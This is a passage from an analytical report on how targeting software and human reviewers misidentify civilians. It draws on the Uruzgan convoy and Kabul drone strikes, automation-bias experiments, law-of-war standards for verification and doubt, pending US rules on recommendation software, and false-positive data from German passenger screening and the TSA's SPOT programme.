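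More importantly, object accuracy doesn't measure whether the people in a vehicle are fighters. Software that found every vehicle in Syria and never mistook anything else for one would have a perfect score, and it would still have detected Barakat and his friends.

Some retired commanders think the benefits outweigh these problems. General Votel favours AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people. Lieutenant General David Deptula says the important distinction is whether AI supports or controls the decision to attack (Task & Purpose quotes both). A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply includes no casualty or error figures.

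A faster targeting process could make more mistakes in total even if it is more accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a slow process leads to attacks on 1,300 targets, 5% of them mistakes, while a fast one leads to attacks on 13,000, 1% of them mistakes. The fast process has a lower error rate but results in 130 mistakes, compared with 65 for the slow one.

The war in Iran has so far been a poor example for supporters who might argue that a faster campaign could end a war sooner and save lives overall. By July, Admiral Cooper of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, but by O'Connor's account the war was still going on in late November.

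## Does human review catch the false alarms?

Armed forces usually respond to concerns about false alarms by saying that people check the alerts, as Admiral Cooper and the IDF both did. How much these checks protect civilians depends on how well the reviewers recognise innocent behaviour. Two US strikes in Afghanistan are among the best-documented cases of people misreading such behaviour. There is no public evidence that scoring software picked out the targets in either strike.

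### A convoy in Uruzgan

Early on 21 February 2010, US Special Forces and Afghan troops landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to search for a bomb factory. They soon intercepted radio messages calling Taliban fighters to an attack. Just before 5 a.m. the crew of an American gunship found three vehicles a few kilometres to the north, heading towards the village. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. American helicopters later attacked the vehicles, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

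The geographer Derek Gregory has reconstructed the night from the military's investigation and the aircrews' recorded conversations. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) made the official transcript of those conversations public in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, after a freedom of information request by the Los Angeles Times. According to Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), on Geographical Imaginations, the air controller with the ground force called the vehicles "bad" straight away, when the gunship's crew could see only warm shapes in the back.

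A Predator drone crew based in Nevada then took over surveillance. The pilot reported "tactical movement", and later told investigators he had meant movement unlike the "random manner" he would expect of "normal civilians". He was comparing the travellers with a baseline he had imagined, since people driving together to the same place don't move at random.

Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, in Geographical Imaginations, follows the crew through the next three hours. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, reported one child near a vehicle at 5.36 a.m. and two children two minutes later. A member of the drone crew doubted that anybody would have children out at that hour, and the pilot told the ground force about two "possible children". When the screeners said that a child was helping the men load a vehicle, the pilot said this made the child guilty. The crew saw what looked like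 a scuffle at one of the trucks and reported a potential use of human shields. When the travellers stopped for the dawn prayer, a crew member said this was what the Taliban did.

The crew were also looking for weapons. When they couldn't see any, the pilot suggested that the men were hiding them under their clothes. In more than three and a half hours, observers positively identified only three weapons. Gregory argues that because rifles are so common in Afghanistan, finding so few among so many men was a reason to doubt that they were an attacking force.

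Shortly before 7 a.m. two fighter jets flew over, and the vehicles turned away from Khod. The drone crew thought they might be circling round to attack from the side. A screener wrote that they were too far away for that, but the crew never passed her assessment to the ground force. The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the gunship first saw them and about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters struck. When investigators asked the controller whether the travellers could have done anything to prevent the attack, he said they could have "travelled north".

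Two officers who came to the case late reached opposite conclusions from the same drone video. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer in Kandahar, asked how far away the vehicles were, took the reports of children seriously and saw no sign of hostile intent. He advised against an air strike, and the officers there agreed to have helicopters stop the vehicles and search them. Colonel Gus Benton, at Bagram air base, didn't look at a map, wrongly believed the vehicles were still approaching Khod, and pressed for a strike. The ground commander, who had no video feed and knew nothing of the plan to search the vehicles, sent in the helicopters already supporting him.

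The investigation found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also blamed the command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. The chief investigator recommended dropping the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply hostility.

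### A white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and at least 170 Afghan civilians at Kabul airport. Over the next few days, US forces received more than 60 intelligence reports of further threats, several of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of 29 August, as many as six drones were watching a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, when a white Corolla pulled up.

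The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old electrical engineer at Nutrition and Education International, a Californian aid group. The times and observations below come from General Kenneth McKenzie's briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). The explanations come mainly from Khan's *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (2023) and The Irish Times' *US drone strike mistakenly targeted Afghan aid worker, investigation finds*.

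| Time | What the drones recorded | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8.52 a.m. | The car stops at the suspected compound, where a man hands over a bag | Ahmadi was collecting his boss's laptop |
| 9.05–9.35 a.m. | He picks up a man with a bag and drives to another compound | He was taking colleagues to the office |
| 11.19 a.m. | Three men unload bags and jugs | The jugs were probably water canisters to be filled |
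| 12.11–1.27 p.m. | The men visit an office building | His duties included driving colleagues around Kabul |
| 2.00–3.47 p.m. | Back at the office, men load the boot | He had filled water canisters from a hose to take home |
| 4.11–4.39 p.m. | He drops off three men at different places | He was taking colleagues home |
| 4.51 p.m. | He backs into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport | He had arrived home |

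Two minutes later a Hellfire missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

Khan obtained 66 pages of Central Command's first investigation for The New York Times. They show that analysts took a package for explosives because of its "careful handling and size". The analysts also thought Ahmadi's "erratic route" matched ISIS-K's instructions for avoiding cameras, although anyone dropping three people at three addresses would take a winding route. When Ahmadi reached home, an official found it suspicious that someone shut the gate behind the car and someone ran across the courtyard.

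At about the time the men were unloading jugs, US forces happened to learn that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies, which made matters worse. The analysts were also partly right about the threat, having identified the right make of car and roughly the right neighbourhood. The next day, attackers fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota. Khan puts the launch about 200 metres from the suspected compound, while McKenzie puts it at the compound itself.

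McKenzie insisted that the strike wasn't rushed, since the team had watched the car for eight hours. But he also said they'd had no time to develop a pattern of life. In *‘People’s Lives Are in Your Hands’* (Jones, 2021), a drone operator says that eight hours isn't long and that crews watch some targets for weeks or months. A few mornings might have been enough to learn Ahmadi's routine. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes a New York Times reporter who said Ahmadi's colleagues knew he regularly came in to fill his large water canisters.

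The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people for a second investigation, including 22 directly involved in the strike. The Department of Defense's summary of his findings, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and reports no violation of the law of war. According to Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Said also thought a lack of high-resolution video had played a part.

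The team saw a larger fireball than a Hellfire missile should produce and took this as confirmation that the car had contained explosives. McKenzie later said the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

### Adding up neutral acts

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that support an existing belief. Likelihood ratios show that this bias can do great damage when someone watches a suspect for a long time.

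Suppose the odds that a car is carrying a bomb are 1 to 100 (these figures are invented), and analysts then see the driver do eight things. If they assume a bomber is twice as likely as an ordinary driver to do each one, the odds double eight times, a 256-fold increase, to about 2.6 to 1, or a probability of 72%. But if ordinary drivers do all eight just as often as bombers, the odds should still be 1 to 100.

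Longer surveillance can therefore make an innocent person look more guilty, because it gives the analysts more acts to misread. The eight hours of surveillance that McKenzie cited as a sign of care may have contributed to the mistake. The calculation also assumes that each act is a separate piece of evidence. But one fact, that Ahmadi gave his colleagues lifts, explained his last three stops before home, his passengers and his winding route.

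Analysts can only learn the real ratios by watching people who aren't suspects. McKenzie said his forces tracked many others that day, but nobody as closely as Ahmadi. If one of the six drones had spent the day following white Corollas chosen at random, the analysts would have had some idea of how many drivers in Kabul collect bags, give lifts and carry heavy containers.

In Uruzgan the observers also made a logical mistake that more data could not have corrected. They treated driving towards Khod as a sign of an attack, and driving away as a flanking manoeuvre. They counted a visible rifle against the men, but also the absence of one, and these can't both be evidence that the men were fighters. If fighters are more likely than civilians to show a weapon, they must be less likely to show none, so every hour without a visible weapon should have lowered the suspicion at least slightly.

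### Half of the casualties

Misidentification is common. A study by Larry Lewis's research organisation, which analyses operations for the US military, attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification (CNA, 2018). In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper shot at a farmer in a ditch after a firefight. The other half of the casualties were mostly bystanders or people the attackers hadn't seen.

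An attack can involve both kinds of error. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) points out that in Kabul the military mistook an aid worker for a fighter and also failed to see the children outside the frame of the drone's video.

The "about half" figure is a share of casualties, so it doesn't measure the share of strikes that hit the wrong people. It covers both soldiers who had seconds to decide under fire and analysts who had hours. It may also be too low, because a misidentified man is counted only if somebody later establishes that he was a civilian. Ahmadi was counted because journalists interviewed his family and colleagues. Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called it "righteous", although analysts had concluded within three hours that it had killed at least three children.

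### People checking software

If software had flagged Ahmadi's car, a reviewer would have started with a suspicion from a machine. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's advice without looking for contrary evidence, or despite such evidence.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. They also often followed the aid's wrong recommendations, even though the gauges were always accurate and contradicted it.

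*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to targeting, in which more than 500 participants decided whether people in aerial images were enemies or civilians, and whether to fire a missile. After each first answer, a robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. However, they saw each image only briefly and had no other information to consult, so deferring to the robot was fairly sensible if they believed it was competent.

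People don't always defer to AI advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The influence of the advice also depended on how competent the adviser was said to be.

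The participants in these experiments were students and members of the public. Trained analysts may well be more sceptical, but they work under pressures that a laboratory can't reproduce, such as the aftermath of a bombing three days earlier. The results are good evidence that human review can fail badly, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often it fails in a targeting cell.

### A second look at the same data

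Even a reviewer with no automation bias may catch few mistakes, though an accurate second check could catch most of them. In the invented district of 1,000 people, the software flagged 16 members of the armed group and 49 civilians. Suppose a second check, such as a report from an informant who knows the residents, correctly confirms 90% of the flagged members and wrongly confirms only 10% of the flagged civilians. That leaves about 14 members and 5 civilians, and precision rises from 25% to about 75%.

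Now suppose the second check is an analyst who looks at the same phone records. This analyst might also clear nine in ten civilians chosen at random. But the software picked out the 49 civilians on the list because their records resemble a member's, so they may look just as suspicious to the analyst, who might clear only one in ten. If the analyst still confirms 90% of the members, the list now has 14 members and 44 civilians, and precision is still about 25%.

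What matters is whether the reviewer's mistakes fall on the same people as the software's. A reviewer can add something without new data, for instance by remembering a festival that explains the traffic. Captain Cowan had the same video as everybody else, but he asked about distance and hadn't spent the night expecting an attack. Said, too, told reporters that he had the strike team's data, and "the luxury of time to review that data over weeks", according to Coffee or Die Magazine's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. (He also knew by then that the target was an aid worker, which makes innocent explanations much easier to see.)

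A narrow check catches only the mistakes it tests for. In his 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets, one officer listened for a man's voice. This could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son.

Adding more reviewers doesn't help much if they share the same briefing. Several analysts and commanders followed Ahmadi's car, and their agreement probably reassured them, but they had all started from the same suspicion about a compound. The most useful independent view came from a CIA drone, whose operators saw children, possibly in the car, moments before the missile hit. Central Command later recommended better coordination, but the pages Khan obtained don't include what the CIA had seen.

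### Tools for doubting a target

Lewis's organisation, CNA, drew a different lesson from this record in a 2018 study. It argued that requiring a human to pull the trigger gives limited protection, because people so often misidentify civilians unaided, and that it is better to do some of the work of identifying civilians earlier, when there is time. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan used surveillance before an operation to establish what normal civilian activity looked like. CNA's analysis suggests that this and other changes reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. Because the force changed several practices at once, the analysis can't show how much of the improvement came from studying normal activity beforehand.

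Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, propose software that would flag reasons to hold fire. One tool would monitor the area around a target and warn when more people appear. Another would compare new images with those planners had used to estimate civilian harm, and a third would warn that a drone might have started following the wrong vehicle. They mention Australian field experiments with software that recognises symbols such as the red cross, but most of their ideas were still proposals.

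The Kabul case shows which mistakes such tools might catch. Said found evidence of a child in the video two minutes before the strike, so a warning about people near the car could have saved the family if somebody had acted on it. Before the Minab strike, people reportedly ignored the warnings they had. An alert about a swapped vehicle would not have helped in Kabul, because the team followed the same car all day, and neither tool would have cleared Ahmadi of suspicion.

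To help reviewers catch false alarms, a tool would have to show them how often innocent people do the same things. Some evidence suggests that the format of this information would matter. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave students problems about rare conditions and imperfect tests. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the figures were percentages, and in 46% when they were counts of people. A screen could therefore show a reviewer that 300 of the last 1,000 cars leaving offices in the district had carried heavy containers, and that none was known to have held a bomb.

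Even with counts and no fear of an imminent attack, the students got more than half of their answers wrong. The software would also need real numbers to display. Staff could get some by sampling the drone video that Maven was built to sort through and counting what ordinary drivers put in their cars.

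## How certain does the law require an attacker to be?

Even a reviewer who knew exactly how many innocent drivers carry heavy containers would still have to decide how much doubt is too much. The law of war sets rules on whom attackers may target, what they must presume when unsure, and how thoroughly they must check, but it doesn't specify a required percentage of certainty.

### The presumption and the duty to verify

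The basic rule, distinction, allows attacks on fighters and military objectives but not on civilians. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, adds two rules for uncertain cases. Article 50(1) treats anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

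"Feasible" means practicable or possible at the time. Natali Gbele explains in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that this depends on the information, time and technical means available. A headquarters with a week and six drones must therefore check more than a patrol under fire.

The Protocol binds more than 170 states, including Britain, but not the United States, Israel, Iran or Pakistan. Those four must still follow customary international law, the rules that states treat as binding whether or not they have signed a treaty. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the duty to verify as binding custom. The presumption is less firmly established as custom, because it was written for wars between states and Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, leaves it out. The United States regards its conflict with Al-Qaeda as one that is not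 between states.

In the first edition of its Law of War Manual, in 2015, the US Defense Department denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status, as the Lieber Institute's *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023) recounts. The Manual's reasoning, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, was that fighters might exploit a presumption by mixing with civilians, which would put more civilians at risk. The department reversed its position in 2023, and commanders must now presume that people are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives.

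The Lieber Institute's *A Welcome Change to the Presumption of Civilian Status* praises the revision for correcting a misstatement of the law. An article in Lawfare predicts that the revision will have a more modest effect, partly because the older text had already nearly stated the presumption.

The new wording still differs from the treaty's in a way that could matter for software. The Protocol's presumption lasts as long as there is doubt, while the Manual's lasts until information "indicates" otherwise, and the quoted rule doesn't specify how strongly. An officer in a hurry could argue that a high anomaly score is information that indicates otherwise. But the Manual also calls the presumption the starting point for a good-faith judgement, which is hard to reconcile with attacking someone over one weak signal.

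### Behaviour that removes protection

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Its 2009 guidance sets three conditions for an act to count as direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. It must cause the harm directly, and it must be meant to support one side against the other. Planting a mine under a road that an army uses meets all three conditions.

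Hardly anything that targeting software measures would meet the conditions for losing protection. A man firing a rifle at soldiers loses protection because of what he is doing, so an observer only has to see it correctly. Changing phones every week does not remove protection and can only be evidence of something else about a person, such as membership of an armed group. The doubt is about whether that inference is correct.

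Under a literal reading of the rule, a farmer who fights at night regains protection in the morning. The ICRC addresses this by treating people as members of an organised armed group if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning that their lasting role in the group involves taking a direct part in hostilities. The other side may attack members at any time, even when they are asleep. The group's cooks, recruiters and fundraisers remain civilians unless they also fight.

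Some critics think this category is too narrow, and others think it is too broad. Kenneth Watkin, formerly the Canadian military's top lawyer, objected that an enemy may attack an army's cook at any time but not the cook of an armed group, which gives irregular forces an advantage. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, thought in 2010 that the category already went too far. He pointed out that the treaty's wording is "for such time", not "all the time", and that an attacker may not know that someone has left the group.

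The error rate depends on how membership is defined. The officers who spoke to Abraham said that about 90% of the people in the sample check of Lavender were affiliated with Hamas, but Hamas also ran ministries and a police force. If, hypothetically, 15 of every 90 affiliated people had no combat role, only about 75% of those marked would be lawful targets under the ICRC's test.

### How much doubt is allowed

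Some lawyers want a high and roughly fixed standard. They argue that a civilian's right not to be attacked shouldn't shrink because the attacker is short of time or badly wants the target. They can cite the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which says that even a slight doubt obliges planners to seek more information. They can also cite the Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 judgment on targeted killings, which required thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activities and put a heavy burden of proof on the army. Neither text gives a numerical threshold for certainty.

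Others ask what a reasonable commander would conclude. In 2003, in a case about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person unless the available information makes it reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. Britain had given attackers more leeway when it ratified the Protocol in 1998, declaring that the presumption applies only where "substantial doubt" remains and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in 2019 that no fixed threshold could work, because the certainty required depends on factors such as the value of the target and the risk of waiting.

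The case for flexibility is strongest at a checkpoint, where a soldier may have three seconds to decide about an approaching car. If soldiers could not meet a standard in that time, they would either ignore it or be killed following it. But under a flexible standard, soldiers can act with the most doubt when they are most afraid, which is also when they most easily misread behaviour. In Kabul, the danger of another airport bombing would have been a reason to accept more doubt about Zemari Ahmadi, but it also led the attackers to mistake his water canisters for explosives.

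A fixed threshold, such as 95% certainty, has its own problems. An attacker cannot apply it without knowing how often the evidence is wrong. It could also be too lenient, since an attacker who is 95% certain should still make a two-minute phone call if that would settle the matter.

### A 90% flag and a 20% flag

Suppose two programs have each flagged 100 people as fighters, one with a precision of 90% and the other with a precision of 20%. An independent check confirms 90% of the fighters and wrongly confirms 10% of the civilians.

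| | Fighters | Civilians | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program, flag only | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| After one check | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| Second program, flag only | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After one check | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| After a second, separate check | 16 | 1 | 95% |

A flag that is right only 20% of the time can't justify an attack by itself on either view, because a commander who knew the figure would know that the person was probably a civilian. The case is harder when a catastrophe is imminent. If there is a one-in-five chance that a car holds a bomb that would kill 170 people, waiting would lead to 34 deaths on average. Firing would still mean killing a driver who is probably innocent, which the presumption of civilian status exists to prevent, though it might tempt someone who thinks that the required certainty falls as the stakes rise.

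The two views disagree more about the 90% flag. A strict fixed standard would rule it out because it falls short of near certainty, while a reasonable commander under fire might act on it. But if the target is a man asleep at home whom drones could watch for another week, an attacker who skips an independent check isn't doing everything feasible, since one such check would cut the share of civilians from 10% to about 1%. The two standards therefore lead to much the same answer for planned strikes, where lists of names are most useful.

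The 90% is also an average for the whole list, while article 50(1) concerns an individual person. Of 1,000 people flagged, precision might be 96% for the 800 with high scores and only 66% for the 200 just above the threshold, which still averages 90%. If staff know that a particular phone belongs to a reporter, the average for the list is no longer the right figure for him.

A commander who attacks all 1,000 knows that about 100 of them are civilians, though not which ones. Andersin, in her Lieber Institute article on Lavender, argues that it is unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards when civilian deaths are foreseeable. One reply is that every army knows some of its targets will be mistakes, and the law still allows it to fight. This reply is weaker if an easy check would have found most of the mistakes.

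The rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, does little to protect these 100 people. Planners weigh the expected harm to bystanders against the military gain, and they count hitting a misidentified civilian as part of that gain.

### Verifying the tool

A score can't verify a target that the same score picked out. A score from a second program could be a real check if that program used different data and somebody knew how reliable the score was. Being statistical wouldn't disqualify it as evidence, since informants and satellite analysts make mistakes too.

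The strike on the school in Minab drew attention to whether the law requires anyone to find that out, though AI's role in the strike is still unclear. Gbele argues that where software influences target selection, the duty to verify includes checking the software's accuracy and reliability. This treats software as another source that commanders must evaluate. She points out that they already have to assess intelligence they get from others, and that according to a report for the Yugoslavia tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, they should have an effective system for evaluating information about targets.

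Marta Bo reaches a similar conclusion in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She thinks failing to configure such platforms properly would itself breach the duty of precaution, because they let planners choose their datasets and can flag old data. Just Security adds that the responsibility for verification "cannot be delegated to an algorithm".

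Article 57 covers those who plan attacks as well as officers in the field, and a headquarters that adopts a tool can test it. This seems to answer the obvious objection that the article requires verifying targets, not tools, and that an officer in the field can't audit classified software. Gbele's reading is also preferable for a practical reason, which is that the law judges commanders on the information they had. If nobody has a duty to measure a tool's errors, an army that never measures them gives its commanders less reason to doubt the tool, and so a better legal defence.

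Breaking these rules isn't necessarily a war crime. According to Just Security, an attack based on stale data probably lacks the necessary intent. It suggests prosecuting dereliction of duty under US military law instead, which requires only negligence. Bo thinks the failures at Minab were so plain that it would be difficult to argue that those responsible hadn't at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians. Software could make intent harder to establish, because each person in the chain may honestly have trusted the step before.

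### Rules for software that only recommends

The best-known US policy on military AI is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

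Software that recommends a target to a person fits neither definition because it doesn't engage the target. If an officer spends 20 seconds approving a name from a list and then orders a guided missile strike on the man's house, a human operator has selected the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fall under the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would go further and treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system.

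The public version of the directive dates from January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth, worried that a rushed revision might shorten testing or reduce human judgement. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December.

Other Pentagon policy has been moving towards faster adoption of AI. In January 2026, Hegseth required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Neither limit would stop an officer from asking a model to suggest targets. According to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't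 always followed, report shows* (2026), a congressional watchdog reported in October that military AI projects don't always follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The projects it surveyed included software for recognising targets.

Congress has come closer to regulating recommendations. The defence act for 2026 requires a standard way of assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. For 2027, a House draft would require guidelines for AI that supports or recommends the use of force, and it names target development. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the text. The Senate committee's draft would make the military keep records of target selection data and logic, and log failures and near misses. That draft would assign the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has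 proposed cutting by two thirds.

| Rule | Does it reach software that only recommends targets? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction and verification | Yes, through the people who use it | Binding, by treaty or custom |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not clearly | In force; update ordered in June 2026 |
| 2026 defence act | Yes, if it counts as an AI model in use | Law |
| House draft for 2027 | Yes, explicitly | No sign of enactment by early December |
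| Senate draft for 2027 | At least partly | No sign of enactment by early December |
| UN talks | No, they concern autonomous weapons | No treaty |

Some allied policies cover military AI in general. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites Britain's standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principle that people must apply appropriate judgement and care, neither of which specifies an acceptable error rate.

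States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. In 2023 the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding treaty by 2026, but in July 2026 governments still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

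## What do error counts from civilian screening systems show?

No armed force appears to have published how often its targeting software flags the wrong people. Police, border and airport agencies also search large populations for suspicious behaviour, and some of their programmes have left records that outsiders could check.

Mistakes are easier to find in these programmes than in targeting. Officers can open a suitcase, compare a passport with a face or ask a driver where he is going, and the person flagged, unlike someone killed in a strike, can complain afterwards. The data usually come with a name or a number plate, whereas an analyst looking at phone records may not know whose phone it is. A wrong flag at an airport typically delays a traveller by a few minutes, though in the Chinese region of Xinjiang it could lead to detention. Error rates from these systems can't simply be applied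 to a war zone, but the records show what is needed to count errors.

### German air passengers

Airlines flying to and from Germany send passenger data to a central system. Software compares the data with police databases of wanted people and objects (including lost and stolen identity papers) and with patterns meant to reveal suspicious journeys. Staff at the Federal Criminal Police Office check every match by hand before passing it to border officers.

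The figures are public because an opposition party, Die Linke, keeps asking for them in parliament. The government's latest answer, in the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), gives these totals for 2025:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once | 176,893,553 |
| Cases from database matches | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 4,615 |
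| Cases confirmed by hand and passed on | 100,406 |
| Wanted people whom officers met and identified | 12,819 |

The software produced 247,042 cases, and staff rejected 146,636 of them. Therefore, 59% of the cases were false positives at this stage, although the software wrongly flagged only about one passenger in 1,200.

The next stage is harder to calculate. Of the cases passed on, 76,204 concerned objects, and the government has no figures on what came of them. That leaves about 24,200, and officers met and identified the right person in 53% of these. The other 47% is an upper limit on the false discovery share, because some of the people sought had booked a flight and never boarded it. (The subtraction is approximate, since one case can contain several matches.)

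Even a correct match shows only that the passenger is the person named in a police notice. The largest group of correctly matched passengers, 5,408 people, were due for a targeted check, and police wanted to locate another 2,848. A further 1,556 had arrest notices, or one for every 159 cases the software produced. The 2024 total was almost the same, at 1,525 arrests according to heise's *BKA*, although the system processed about 15% more passengers in 2025.

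The false discovery share seems to have fallen from about 80% in 2022 to about 57% in 2024. In 2022, staff passed on 87,845 of 441,608 matches and rejected the rest, according to an earlier Bundestag paper. Some of the drop may come from a change in counting, because the 2025 answer groups repeated matches for the same passenger and flight into one case and the 2022 total may not.

These numbers mostly measure how well software matches passengers to entries on a list, which is a different task from spotting odd behaviour. The mistakes are probably similar to the one made about the Gaza resident who shared a militant's name. Pattern matches, which are closest to anomaly-based targeting, made up less than 2% of the cases. The government did not report separately how many of them staff confirmed, so the share that were false could be anything from zero to 100%.

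### Watching passengers for fear

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), in which officers did by eye roughly what an anomaly detector does with data. They compared travellers with what was normal at that airport, gave points for signs of stress, fear or deception, and stopped anyone whose score passed a threshold. TSA thought an officer needed less than 30 seconds to assess an average passenger. Officers chatted with the people they stopped while searching their bags, and referred anyone who scored enough further points to the police.

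By 2012 about 3,000 officers were doing this at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined it in *Aviation Security* (2013). At 49 airports over two years, officers had stopped about 61,000 passengers and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365. So 86% of the passengers stopped were not referred to the police, and 96% of those referred were not arrested. Overall, 99.4% of the passengers stopped were not arrested.

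Arrests are a poor measure of whether SPOT found the people it was meant to find, because the recorded reasons included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. TSA said that 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but it rarely if ever heard the outcome. If no terrorist was among the 61,000, the false discovery share was 100%. Officers may also have stopped somebody dangerous and let them go.

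A 2011 study for the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, gave TSA's defenders a better argument than the arrest figures. It compared 23,265 passengers selected by SPOT with 71,589 whom officers were supposed to select at random. It concluded that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the measure. High-risk meant, for example, carrying a forged document or being arrested.

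Most targeting systems lack a random comparison group. TSA had one for SPOT, but GAO found that TSA had handled it badly. Officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and could have searched them less carefully. At one airport, officers called out a number that felt random, such as "seven", and stopped the seventh person in line. TSA also collected 61% of the random sample in three summer months, compared with 33% of the SPOT sample, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of traveller.

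The scoring also distorted the comparison between SPOT and random selection. Passengers selected by SPOT already had points when the search began, so they needed fewer additional points to be referred to police. With invented figures, if six points led to a search and ten to a referral, a passenger selected by SPOT would need at most four more, while a random passenger might need all ten. Since only police could make an arrest, SPOT's passengers were more likely to be arrested even if the two groups were equally guilty. The gap in arrests may therefore have been much larger than any real difference in guilt.

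GAO also checked whether officers applied the signs consistently. Over two years, officers' average referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked. Differences between airports explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO examined. GAO interviewed 25 officers, and 21 said certain behaviours were open to interpretation. Across more than 400 earlier studies, people who tried to spot deception from behaviour were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

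GAO describes a small study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers picked for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers picked at random, which on its own would have made the programme look successful. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who had similar physical attributes, and they concluded that the first result was "more the result of profiling".

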